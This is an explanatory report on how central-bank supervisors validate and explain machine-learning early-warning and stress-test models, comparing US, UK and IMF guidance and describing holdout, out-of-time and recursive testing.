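# Validation and explainability of machine-learning models in central-bank financial supervision

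## What supervisors use these models for

Bank supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks are sound and make them fix any problems. The supervisor is the central bank in some countries and a separate agency in others. Supervisors collect financial returns from banks, send in examiners, and can order a bank to raise money or stop paying dividends. Some of this work now depends on statistical models, including machine-learning models, which a computer fits to past data without anyone writing out the rules by hand. Validation is an authority's check of whether a model is good enough for its job. Explainability is how far a person can find out why the model gave a particular output.

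The usual argument for bank supervision is that watching a bank closely is expensive and each depositor would rather leave it to the others, so depositors in effect hand the job to an authority with the expertise and scale to do it. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), traces this argument through the economic literature. Much of the watching concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

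An authority may supervise thousands of banks with far fewer examiners. Early-warning models help it decide where to send those examiners. Stress-test models help it judge whether a bank has enough capital to withstand a hypothetical recession.

### The two kinds of model

An early-warning model estimates the probability that a bank, or a country's whole banking system, will enter distress within a set period, often one or two years. It uses data from the bank's balance sheet (capital, bad loans, dependence on funding that can be withdrawn quickly), from markets (the share price, the cost of insuring the bank's debt) and from the economy (unemployment, house prices, credit growth). Supervisors can rank banks by this probability and look more closely at those above a threshold, perhaps by calling the bank or inspecting it earlier.

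Outright bank failures are few, so model builders often also count rescues, forced mergers or a sharp fall in the supervisor's rating as distress. In the United States that rating is CAMELS, a grade from 1 (sound) to 5 (near failure) that covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) reported a proposal from the council of US bank regulators to reshape CAMELS. If regulators adopt the proposal, a model trained on the old ratings will be predicting a grade that examiners no longer award in the same way.

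A stress-test model projects a bank's losses, income and capital in a hypothetical economic scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. To project loan losses, it usually multiplies the probability that borrowers default in the scenario, the share of the loan that the bank loses when they do, and the amount they owe. Other parts of the model project interest income, costs and trading losses. Suppose a bank has capital of 12 billion and risk-weighted assets of 100 billion (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more). If the model projects 7 billion of losses and 3 billion of income, capital falls to 8 billion and the capital ratio falls from 12% to 8%, ignoring taxes, dividends and any change in the assets.

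The Federal Reserve has used the projected fall in capital, four percentage points in the example, to set a buffer that each large US bank must hold on top of its minimum. Authorities elsewhere treat the result more as one input to a judgement about the bank. In the example, an error of one billion in projected losses changes the result by one percentage point.

Early-warning models are also easier to check against later events than stress-test models. If an early-warning model gives a bank a 2% chance of distress within a year, that bank's outcome is little evidence of whether the estimate was good, but the outcomes of a few thousand such forecasts can show whether the probabilities were accurate. A stress-test projection is conditional on a scenario that almost never occurs, so there is rarely an outcome to compare it with.

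### How the models work, and how people score them

Most early-warning models are trained on a table in which each row is one bank in one quarter. The last column records whether distress followed, and each other column is a feature (an input variable, such as the capital ratio). Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the last column.

Logistic regression is the oldest method still in wide use here. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

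$$p = \frac{e^{s}}{1+e^{s}}, \qquad s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

In a logistic regression, a score of −3 gives a probability of 4.7%, and a score of −2 gives 11.9%. Anyone can see from the weights whether each feature raises or lowers the probability. But the model adds up the features' separate effects, so it misses how they work in combination unless the builder includes a term for it. For example, thin capital may be harmless in a bank with steady deposits but fatal in one whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight.

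A random forest finds such combinations automatically. It combines hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions (is capital below 8%? are more than half the deposits uninsured?) that ends in an estimate. Each tree is built from a random resample of the rows, with a random subset of the features available at each question. The forest averages the trees' estimates, and this average is much steadier than the estimate from a single tree.

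Boosted trees also combine many trees, but they grow one after another, and each new tree is trained mainly to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The final output is the sum of the trees' contributions. This method often predicts very well on tabular data, but it needs monitoring because it will eventually fit noise if enough trees are added.

A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. With enough units, a network can represent almost any relationship, but it usually needs more data than a record of bank failures contains. Supervisors also can't interpret its weights individually, as they can with a logistic regression.

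All four methods can overfit, meaning the model fits chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. If the three banks that failed in some year all happened to have headquarters in the same city, a flexible model may treat the city as a danger sign. To guard against this, the builder tests the model on cases not used in training.

At a given threshold, a model's hit rate is the share of real distress cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of calm cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one figure. It is the chance that the model ranks a random distress case above a random calm one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Two distressed banks and three calm ones form six distressed-calm pairs, and a model that orders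 five of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.83.

These scores can make a model look better than it is when distress is rare. If 50 of 5,000 banks will get into trouble, a model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 40 of them, along with 495 of the 4,950 sound banks. Only about one in thirteen of the 535 flagged banks is heading for distress.

### What a wrong answer costs

How useful that list is depends on how much harm its errors do. A needless inspection takes examiners away from another bank for some weeks and annoys the bank they visit. Staff who have followed up many false alarms may start ignoring new ones, and depositors may withdraw their money if they learn that a supervisor has marked their bank as weak. A missed failure can cost the deposit insurer billions and spread to other banks.

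Put the cost of a missed failure at *M* and that of a needless inspection at *F*, and assume, generously, that an inspection always prevents the damage. Then inspecting a bank with distress probability *p* is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a failure is twenty times as bad as making a needless inspection, the supervisor should inspect every bank whose predicted probability of failure is above 4.8%. It is then worth working through a list even if twelve in thirteen of the banks on it are false alarms. But this threshold is only right if about five in a hundred banks given a 5% probability of failure do fail. AUROC cannot show this because it only measures how well the model ranks banks by risk.

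The assumption that inspections prevent damage is the weakest part. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, failed in March 2023 after its depositors ran, and supervisors are still arguing about why nobody stopped it. *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026) covers the early findings of a review commissioned by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Bowman said the findings supported a call for new reporting practices among the Fed's supervisors. Such practices concern what the Fed's staff pass on to each other, and a better model would not change that.

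An early-warning model does harm at the few banks it gets badly wrong, and a person normally decides whether to act on its alarms. When a stress test feeds into a capital requirement, however, the result affects how much capital every bank in the exercise must hold. If the requirement is too low, the bank will be short of capital in a recession. If it is too high, it ties up owners' money and may make loans more expensive or scarcer, and the bank has good reason to contest it. A flaw in a shared model can also push all the banks' results in the same direction, so the errors do not average out across the system.

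### Whose model it is

The models discussed so far are supervisors' own models, which they run for their own work. Banks also use models to decide who gets a loan, to catch fraud and, with permission, to calculate some of their own capital requirements. These are bank models, which the bank builds and is responsible for, and which the supervisor reviews from outside.

The distinction matters because most written guidance on validation addresses banks' models. When a supervisor finds a bank's model inadequate, it can demand changes. Nobody has quite the same power over the supervisor's own model, so any challenge has to come from colleagues, auditors, legislators or the banks affected by it.

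Stress tests can use the supervisor's models or the banks' own. The Federal Reserve projects losses with its own models. In the European Union's regular exercise, banks apply their own models to a common scenario, and the authorities then challenge the results. Similar-looking stress-test figures may therefore come from models subject to quite different rules.

Reviewing other people's models also takes skills that many authorities say they lack. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, cite a survey of 148 supervisors in which 54% reported too little capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. Such an authority would presumably struggle to check its own machine-learning models too.

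### How much of this is in real use

Most published figures cover suptech (supervisory technology), which means innovative technology that authorities use in their own work. By that measure, adoption has been quick. Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, give 54 authorities with suptech in 2022 and 197, in 140 countries, in the 2025 edition of the State of SupTech report, a yearly survey from the University of Cambridge. The Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) counted 164. Only 127 authorities answered that year's survey, so the total must include some that the Lab knew of from other sources, and part of the rise may be due to better counting.

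*AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Bains, Conde and colleagues (2025), reports that most deployed suptech tools support descriptive and diagnostic analysis. They show what happened and help someone work out why, which need not involve prediction. *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, from the trade publication Central Banking, found the same emphasis in 2025. Of the 33 authorities, 21 used suptech, and nearly all of those 21 used it to collect and check data.

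Text tools make up a second large group. Bains and colleagues report that the Bank of Thailand uses AI to analyse the minutes of banks' board meetings, and the European Central Bank uses it to flag problems in the questionnaires that test whether people are fit to run a bank. Recent growth seems strongest in this group. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three quarters of 35 authorities now use some AI in supervision, most commonly for summarising, against about a quarter a year earlier. In the 2025 survey that Fernández and colleagues cite, most use of generative AI, which writes text, was still at an early stage, with 16% of authorities reporting pilots, 16% limited deployment and 2% sustained deployment.

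Predictive models are harder to count. In the 2024 State of SupTech survey, 42% of authorities reported predictive or prescriptive analytics, slightly fewer than the year before, but that category could include ordinary regression. Gambacorta and colleagues classify data from the same survey more strictly, separating proofs of concept, which test whether something can be done, from working prototypes and from deployed tools that staff use in daily supervision. Of the 76 authorities that answered the questions on AI, 34% were exploring or piloting it and five (6.6%) had deployed it.

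The most detailed recent figures are in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from April, which covers 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Nearly half were still exploring AI or barely using it, a third were piloting, and a fifth had gone further. The Centre also broke the answers down by task, leaving out authorities for which a task did not apply:

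| Task | Authorities answering | Full deployment | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance and misconduct | 74 | 7 | 16 |
| Prudential, solvency and liquidity risk | 89 | 5 | 10 |
| Systemic risk monitoring | 107 | 4 | 17 |
| Scenario generation and forecasting | 103 | 5 | 10 |
| Stress testing of the financial system | 98 | 4 | 9 |

Early-warning models would fall mainly under prudential risk and systemic risk, where about one authority in twenty has anything fully deployed. That share may overstate the use of early-warning models, since the rows are grouped by task rather than technique, and a language model that summarises liquidity reports could count.

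Fernández and colleagues report that 304 of the 390 suptech tools in a catalogue kept by the firm Digital Transformation Solutions involve AI, and that 61% of those are deployed. These figures suggest far more advanced adoption, but the catalogue counts tools, so a few active authorities can account for many entries, and authorities with no tools do not appear.

Supervisors in poorer countries are further behind. Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, surveyed 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies for the World Bank and found that most were at an early stage of using AI for core supervisory tasks. One authority had software that flags loans for which a bank has recognised too little expected loss. Several authorities stressed that supervisors should keep the final decision and be able to give reasons for it.

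The sources name few authorities that have predictive models. Bains and colleagues list the Bank of England, which uses AI tools to monitor banking distress and financial crises and to forecast growth. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists Economic Trend Modeling, a deployed tool built with predictive machine learning. According to another edition of the inventory, the tool combines the probabilities that several methods calculate for an economic event in the next twelve months. It has the form of an early-warning model, but it belongs to the Fed's monetary affairs division and concerns the economy rather than individual banks.

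Supervisors may deploy a tool without acting on its output. Prenio's *Peering through the hype* (2024), a study for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, looked at how tools move from experiment into supervision. Gambacorta and colleagues cite it as finding that only a few authorities regard suptech as integral to their supervisory work.

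## The written rules and whom they bind

Authorities' written standards for banks' models fall under model risk management, the rules and routines by which an institution builds, checks, approves and monitors its models. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found that only a few national authorities had such standards. They reviewed those of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

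The oldest text in that review is SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The British counterpart is SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

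All three concern banks' models. The nearest equivalent for supervisors' own models is the toolkit that Bains and colleagues wrote at the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | Federal Reserve, 2026 | Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023 | Bains and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Banks of all sizes | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own capital models | Supervisory authorities |
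| Status | Guidance | Guidance, expressly unenforceable | Supervisory expectations | Staff working paper |
| Unseen data | Back-test on a period outside model development | Testing "may include" out-of-sample and out-of-time tests | Test on real data from varied economic conditions | Keep training and test data separate |
| Choice of features | Give evidence for the variables and analyse their effect | Assess inputs and data selection | Choose conceptually sound variables | Select relevant variables, usually dropping highly correlated ones |
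| Explainability | Implicit | Interpretability measures are one option | Counts towards the model's complexity rating | A goal, with a possible cost in performance |
| Documentation | Evidence for all model choices | "Adequate" documentation | Enough for an outside expert to replicate the results | Record data decisions and the model's life cycle |

### The American guidance for banks

In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote mostly in terms of what banks "should" do, and they divided validation into three parts. Evaluating a model's conceptual soundness means checking its design, data and the reasons for choosing each variable. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as products and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

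Outcomes analysis includes back-testing, which the agencies defined as comparing a bank's forecasts with outcomes from a period not used to build the model. They also considered tests on a holdout set (data kept out of model building) important, but wrote that these do not replace back-testing. A holdout set can come from the same years as the training data, in which case the model is tested under the same economic conditions it was trained on.

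The agencies also addressed cases where a bank has too little data to validate a model before using it, which is normal when predicting bank failures. The bank was to document the gap, tell the model's users and senior management, and apply other controls to the results. If a model forecast far into the future, the bank was to track its performance over shorter periods, starting soon after launch, and eventually back-test it.

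SR 26-2 keeps the three parts and much of the vocabulary, but most of the instructions are now descriptions of sound practice. Out-of-sample and out-of-time testing are now examples of what testing "may include". In 2011 the agencies wanted banks to review every model at least once a year, whereas under SR 26-2 the timing depends on the model, its purpose and the data. A bank may also start using a model before finishing its validation. The agencies give the example of an urgent business need, and they pair it with limits on use or closer monitoring.

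The wording on independence is also looser. Under the 2011 text, the people who validated a model generally should not be those who built or used it, and should have no stake in the result. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now look for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. The change is smaller than it may seem, because the 2011 text already said that independence was not an end in itself and should be judged by actions and outcomes.

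In 2011 the agencies expected published research and sound industry practice to support a model's design in general. In SR 26-2 they accept that reviewing the theory may matter for some models, while interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. This is the most interesting change for machine learning, because a random forest contains no economic theory to review and a bank now has another way to defend one. SR 26-2 does not specify which interpretability measures are good enough. It also replaces the 2011 expectation that validators assess the choice of variables, and analyse how each affects the output, with a more general reference to inputs and data selection.

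The guidance on documentation is also less detailed. Under the 2011 text, a sound development process produced written evidence for every important choice, including the theory, assumptions, data and calculations. SR 26-2 still includes documenting the design in the check on conceptual soundness, but its separate passage on documentation is a short paragraph on how good records help a bank keep operating and follow up on recommendations.

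The agencies state in SR 26-2 that it contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The FDIC's covering notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says instead that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. A footnote to the guidance supports the FDIC's version, because it preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore skip out-of-time testing without breaking a rule, but if an untested model leads it into unsound lending, its supervisor can still act.

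The Federal Reserve's 2011 cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, applied to every banking organisation the Fed supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. By contrast, the agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models or do unusual business. They have also narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them.

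In another footnote, the agencies say the principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic (agentic systems carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy). The guidance therefore covers a boosted-tree model that predicts loan defaults but not a language model that drafts credit memos. The bank is to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

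This left American banks, for a while, with less official text on AI than before. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a booklet for its examiners that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, had updated the 2011 guidance to cover AI. The OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) has since issued a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI. It covers agents and has sections on extending model risk management, testing, documentation and independent challenge. It still concerns what banks do, and the OCC's examiners appear in it only as evaluators.

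### Bank rules in Britain and elsewhere

SS1/23 applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its principles cover all the models that inform these firms' business decisions, including models bought from vendors. Other banks may follow them voluntarily.

The PRA sets firmer expectations than the American agencies. It expects each firm's board to approve a policy, a named senior manager to be accountable for the whole framework, and the firm to assess itself against the principles at least once a year and plan how to fix any shortcomings. The firm need not routinely send the results to the PRA but must be able to produce them. These remain expectations, though, and the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarifies that meeting SS1/23 is not a condition for getting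 permission to use an internal capital model, and that a firm has twelve months to comply after first receiving permission.

The same amendments applied SS1/23 more fully to banks' stress-test models. Firms with permission to use their own capital models now assess their stress-test practices against SS1/23, while other firms continue to use SS3/18, an older statement written specifically for stress testing. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show that both groups must report the findings in their internal capital assessments. None of these requirements apply to the models that the Bank of England runs itself.

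The Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to test a model on actual observations from a variety of economic conditions, and then on plausible scenarios, to find out how much conditions can change before performance becomes unacceptable. Where practicable, it also wants them to compare the model with a challenger model, a second model built on different assumptions or in a different way. SS1/23 contains no rule on how to divide the data, so a firm has to justify its own split.

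SS1/23 defines a model's "operating boundaries" as the range of data that its builders used to estimate it, including how the variables moved together. Firms should assume that model risk rises outside those boundaries, and the PRA gives the example of an economic index under shock or stress. Severe scenarios often lie near or beyond the edge of past experience, so a stress-test model may be most important in the conditions where the PRA advises trusting it less.

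SS1/23 also sets a stricter documentation standard than SR 26-2. An independent expert should be able to understand from the records how the model works, identify its main assumptions and limitations, and reproduce its estimates and results. A reviewer can test this by trying to reproduce the results, and a firm that has lost the exact data extract or the training settings will fail that test.

The PRA sets no minimum level of explainability. Instead, a model that is hard to explain may get a higher complexity rating, which helps determine how intensively and how often the bank has to validate it. A bank can therefore keep an opaque model if it rates the model honestly and accepts more checking.

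In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) presented its findings on AI models to chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it supervises, in slides published as *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025). Some firms had classified machine-learning models inconsistently with their own policies. For instance, a policy might require every such model to be rated at least medium complexity, while the firm's inventory listed some as low. The PRA also thought firms were monitoring AI models too rarely, and suggested that six months between checks may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. It recommended keeping an approved fallback model ready and, for extreme cases, a kill switch.

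The PRA also warned in the slides that standard cross-validation and popular explanation methods rest on assumptions that often don't hold for real data. It added that a simpler technique may be the better choice where machine learning improves performance only slightly. These remarks have modest formal standing. The PRA presented them as its current thinking, and the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) later described them as observations on how firms were complying with SS1/23.

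That summary comes from three other meetings, where firms gave their views. Participants supported the PRA's general approach to AI, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several doubted that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, could still work as generative and agentic systems spread, and some wanted more weight on testing and monitoring results. The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the Bank intended to build on SS1/23 during 2026 (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

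Supervisors have more power over models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements, because banks need permission to use them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has already used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. The European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in 2025. It expects such models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide explains how the ECB applies capital law that already binds the banks, so a bank that disregards the guide risks having its model refused or restricted.

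Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. In the earlier draft that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, validators had to make sure that the people concerned could understand the model. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines for financial institutions in October 2026, after consulting on a draft that covered generative AI and AI agents, the two areas that SR 26-2 leaves out.

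Most of the national guidelines in the BIS paper do not mention explainability by name. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that it is implicit in other requirements, because a board cannot challenge a model it does not understand and a validator cannot judge the soundness of a design that nobody can describe. The authorities that do use the term define it differently. The PRA defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. US regulators have defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. A model with a precise mathematical account of its output could therefore meet the US definition but not the PRA's, if no board member could follow the account.

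The national texts build on the standards of the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking rules. Its core principles require banks that use risk models to follow their supervisor's standards, including independent validation and testing. These principles bind a bank only through national law or supervision.

### Rules for the supervisors' own models

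A supervisor's early-warning model would easily meet the definition of a model in SR 26-2 or SS1/23, but neither text applies to it, because SR 26-2 covers banking organisations and SS1/23 covers firms. The cover letter to the 2011 guidance mentioned supervisors as users of the document, but only for assessing how well banks managed their models.

The Basel Committee's 2018 principles on stress testing are an exception because the Committee wrote them for authorities as well as banks, so they also apply to the stress tests that supervisors run. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise them, a model has to suit its purpose, and people have to question and re-examine it regularly. These are high-level guidelines, however, and an authority could satisfy them with almost any reasonable kind of test.

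Bains and colleagues go into much more detail, but their toolkit has less official weight because it is a working paper that gives its authors' views and offers no new IMF policy. They recommend that an authority decide who is responsible for a model's results, keep people involved in the decisions it informs, monitor its performance, record its life cycle, and be open about it with those concerned. The team that uses a minor tool could remain responsible for it, but they suggest that a board committee assess any model with large effects and approve it before deployment.

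The practical advice begins with choosing performance measures at the start of a project, before any results can influence the choice. The team then separates training data from test data, using a sampling method suited to the problem, and justifies the design of the test. It records its decisions about cleaning and selecting data so that someone can trace an odd result later. Auditors and compliance officers need to understand the model well enough to challenge it. Comparing the model's output with what inspectors find suits supervisors particularly well, because inspections usually produce findings long before a bank fails and are far more common than failures. But if the model's ratings determine where inspectors go, the banks it rates as safe will get few visits, and the risky banks it misses will be harder to spot.

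Bains and colleagues also suggest using the rules for banks as a benchmark. The frameworks they cite as sources of principles for authorities include SS1/23, Japan's principles, the ECB's guide to internal models and the American guidance of 2011. The American agencies replaced the 2011 guidance six months after the paper came out, so an authority that follows this advice now has to choose between the detailed but withdrawn text and its less demanding replacement.

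Their definition of AI governance comes from the BIS, which published a report in 2025 on how central banks can govern their adoption of AI. That report, too, is advice to central banks, which can set up committees, inventories and approval procedures as they see fit.

The Federal Reserve has made firmer commitments for its stress-test models. Its 2019 policy statement sets out principles for building and validating them. Validators are to be structurally independent of the developers, technically competent, and of sufficient standing within the organisation. These criteria closely resemble the 2011 guidance for banks, in which effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. The policy covers only the Fed's stress tests, not every predictive model it runs, and the Fed's board can amend it. In 2025 the board also proposed disclosing more about the stress-test models.

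The Bank of England's position is less clear. In the April 2026 letter, Breeden described SS1/23 as the framework for firms. Breeden also wrote that the Bank uses AI for predictive analysis that could help forecast bank distress, but named no validation standard for that work. The Bank may well have an internal standard, which a letter to a committee about AI in the financial industry would be unlikely to describe.

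No authority appears to have formally bound itself to the full standard it sets for banks. The Federal Reserve comes closest, with a parallel policy for one family of its own models. Many central banks probably apply something like their bank guidance internally, but an informal practice gives outsiders no text they can hold the authority to.

General laws on AI do little to fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, and places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing an individual's creditworthiness, but not estimating whether a bank will fail. A supervisor's early-warning model for banks therefore seems to fall outside the Act's detailed requirements on testing, records and human oversight, which would apply to a bank's consumer-lending model. Data protection law, which Bains and colleagues mention as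 a possible source of transparency duties, protects people, not banks. It matters when an authority analyses individual borrowers or candidates for a bank's board, but much less when the inputs are capital ratios.

### How well the bank standard would fit

A supervisor could apply some parts of the bank guidance almost unchanged. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff set aside a model's output and use their own judgement. Frequent overrides, or overrides that regularly improve the results, suggest that the model needs work. A supervisor could keep the same record whenever examiners disagree with an early-warning score. Replicating a model from its documents, as in SS1/23, would also work for a supervisor because it does not depend on who owns the model.

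Other parts, such as the definition of model risk, would need rewriting. SR 26-2 defines it as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas in 2011 the agencies also counted poor strategic decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. When a supervisor's model misses a failing bank, others bear most of the financial loss, so an authority that counted only its own losses could conclude that its most important model carried little risk.

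SR 26-2 uses portfolio size as one measure of a model's importance, but this has no direct equivalent in a supervisory authority either. The number of banks whose capital requirements depend on the model, or the total assets of the banks it ranks, could sensibly replace it. A stress-test model used for all large banks would belong in the top tier by either measure and would receive the most frequent and demanding validation.

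The 2011 text also warns about relying on complaints to find errors. The agencies wrote that users of a model are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. Similarly, banks in a supervisor's stress test will look hard for mistakes that raise their capital requirements but have little reason to report those that lower them.

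## Testing on data the model has not seen

A supervisor that cannot count on banks to report errors in its models has to find the errors itself. For an early-warning model, the most direct way is to test it on past cases that were not used to build it. Banks can test their own models the same way, but a bank may have thousands of loan defaults to test on, while a supervisor may have only 20 bank failures. Researchers at central banks have studied how to test with so few cases, using early-warning models like those supervisors run.

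### A holdout test, step by step

Before testing, the team defines distress in writing so that it cannot later pick whichever definition the model predicts best. For their model of banks in the European Union, Lang, Peltonen and Sarlin (2018), in *A framework for early-warning modeling with an application to banks*, counted bankruptcies, defaults, state aid and distressed mergers. A merger counted as distressed if the target bank's capital and loan-loss reserves had fallen below its bad loans in the year before, or if the acquirer received state aid in the year after.

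Next the team fixes the warning horizon. Lang and colleagues chose one to eight quarters. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, looked further ahead because they predicted crises in whole countries, where policies take longer to work. In their data, a country's row for a given quarter has a 1 in the last column if a crisis began 5 to 12 quarters later, and a 0 if none began within 12 quarters. They removed the rows for the one to four quarters before a crisis, when a warning would come late but the country was not calm either.

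The team then splits the data. Bains and colleagues describe a common three-part split: a training set to estimate the model's weights, a validation set to choose settings such as the number of trees, and a test set for the final score. They caution that this may not suit datasets that are small or where one outcome is rare. If a supervisor has 20 distress cases and holds back a fifth of the data for testing, the test set will contain about four of them. With four cases, the hit rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Stratified sampling, which keeps the share of distress cases similar in each part, at least prevents a test set with none. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the cases but has its own problems.

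Before the test, the team freezes the whole model, including the features, the treatment of missing data, the weights and the alarm threshold, and then scores it once. If the team changes the model after a poor result and tests again on the same cases, it starts fitting the model to the test. Suppose ten variants each have a true hit rate of 80%, with independent errors. On 20 distress cases, the highest of their ten observed hit rates will average about 93%. Real variants resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the highest score still tends to overstate the true hit rate.

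### Random, out-of-time and recursive tests

In a random holdout, the team tests the model on rows drawn at random from all years. If twelve banks failed in 2009, some will probably end up in the training set and the rest in the test set. The model can then learn which weaknesses led to failure in 2009 and score well on other banks from that year. A supervisor can learn little from that score about how well the model will predict failures next year.

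Bains and colleagues write that the training and test data must come from the same distribution, or the model may not generalise. A random split more or less guarantees this, but future data may come from a different one. In *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) used data from 28 countries. In that data, 22% of the quarters up to early 2005 came shortly before a crisis, compared with 33% of the later quarters.

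An out-of-time test exposes the model to such changes. The team picks a date, trains the model on everything before it and tests it on everything after. The choice of date matters a lot when crises are rare. Beutel and colleagues began their test period in the third quarter of 2005, with roughly half of the pre-crisis quarters on each side. Holopainen and Sarlin's *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) compares methods on a different dataset. According to Beutel and colleagues, more than 95% of its pre-crisis quarters fell in the test period, so the first models in the test had very few crises to learn from.

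A supervisor would normally update its model as new data arrive, and a recursive test imitates this. Lang and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the information that was available up to the previous quarter.
2. Choose the alarm threshold on the same data.
3. Apply both to the current quarter and record the forecasts.
4. Move forward one quarter and start again.

The weights change every quarter in this test, so the team freezes the procedure instead of the model. It also has to reconstruct what people knew at each date, which is hard partly because outcomes become known late. With a horizon of 12 quarters, a forecast made in the first quarter of 2006 can generally use rows only up to the first quarter of 2003, because the outcomes for later rows were not yet known. Beutel and colleagues excluded those later rows unless a crisis had already occurred within the horizon.

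Data also arrive late, so Lang and colleagues delayed banks' quarterly accounts by two quarters and used annual accounts only from the second quarter of the following year. They delayed market prices by one quarter, and GDP and house prices by two. Features that measure a departure from trend can also let in later information. If a team measures credit in 2006 against a trend fitted to data up to 2016, the trend already reflects the bust. Beutel and colleagues mostly avoided this by using a filter that uses only past data.

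American banks file quarterly accounts, known as call reports, and sometimes revise them later. In *Early warning models in real time*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2000), Gunther and Moore evaluated a major class of early-warning models on both the original and the revised reports. Testing on the revised data overstated the models' accuracy. In *Financial statements and reality*, an article from the same year, they found that banks with new difficulties often understated them, intentionally or not, and that examinations played a significant part in uncovering the problems. A revised report may therefore contain information that an examiner discovered months after the model would have needed it. Because such corrections are hard to undo, an authority has to keep every report as the bank first filed it to test a model fairly.

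Selecting features from the whole dataset can also let information from the future into a test. Lang and colleagues ran one recursive test with eleven features selected this way, re-estimating only the weights each quarter. In a second test, they also reselected the features each quarter. The hit rate was higher in the second test (77%, compared with 69%), but so was the false-alarm rate (39%, compared with 22%). The second test's results are closer to what a supervisor starting in 2006 would have experienced, although Lang and colleagues doubt that an authority would want a model whose features change so often.

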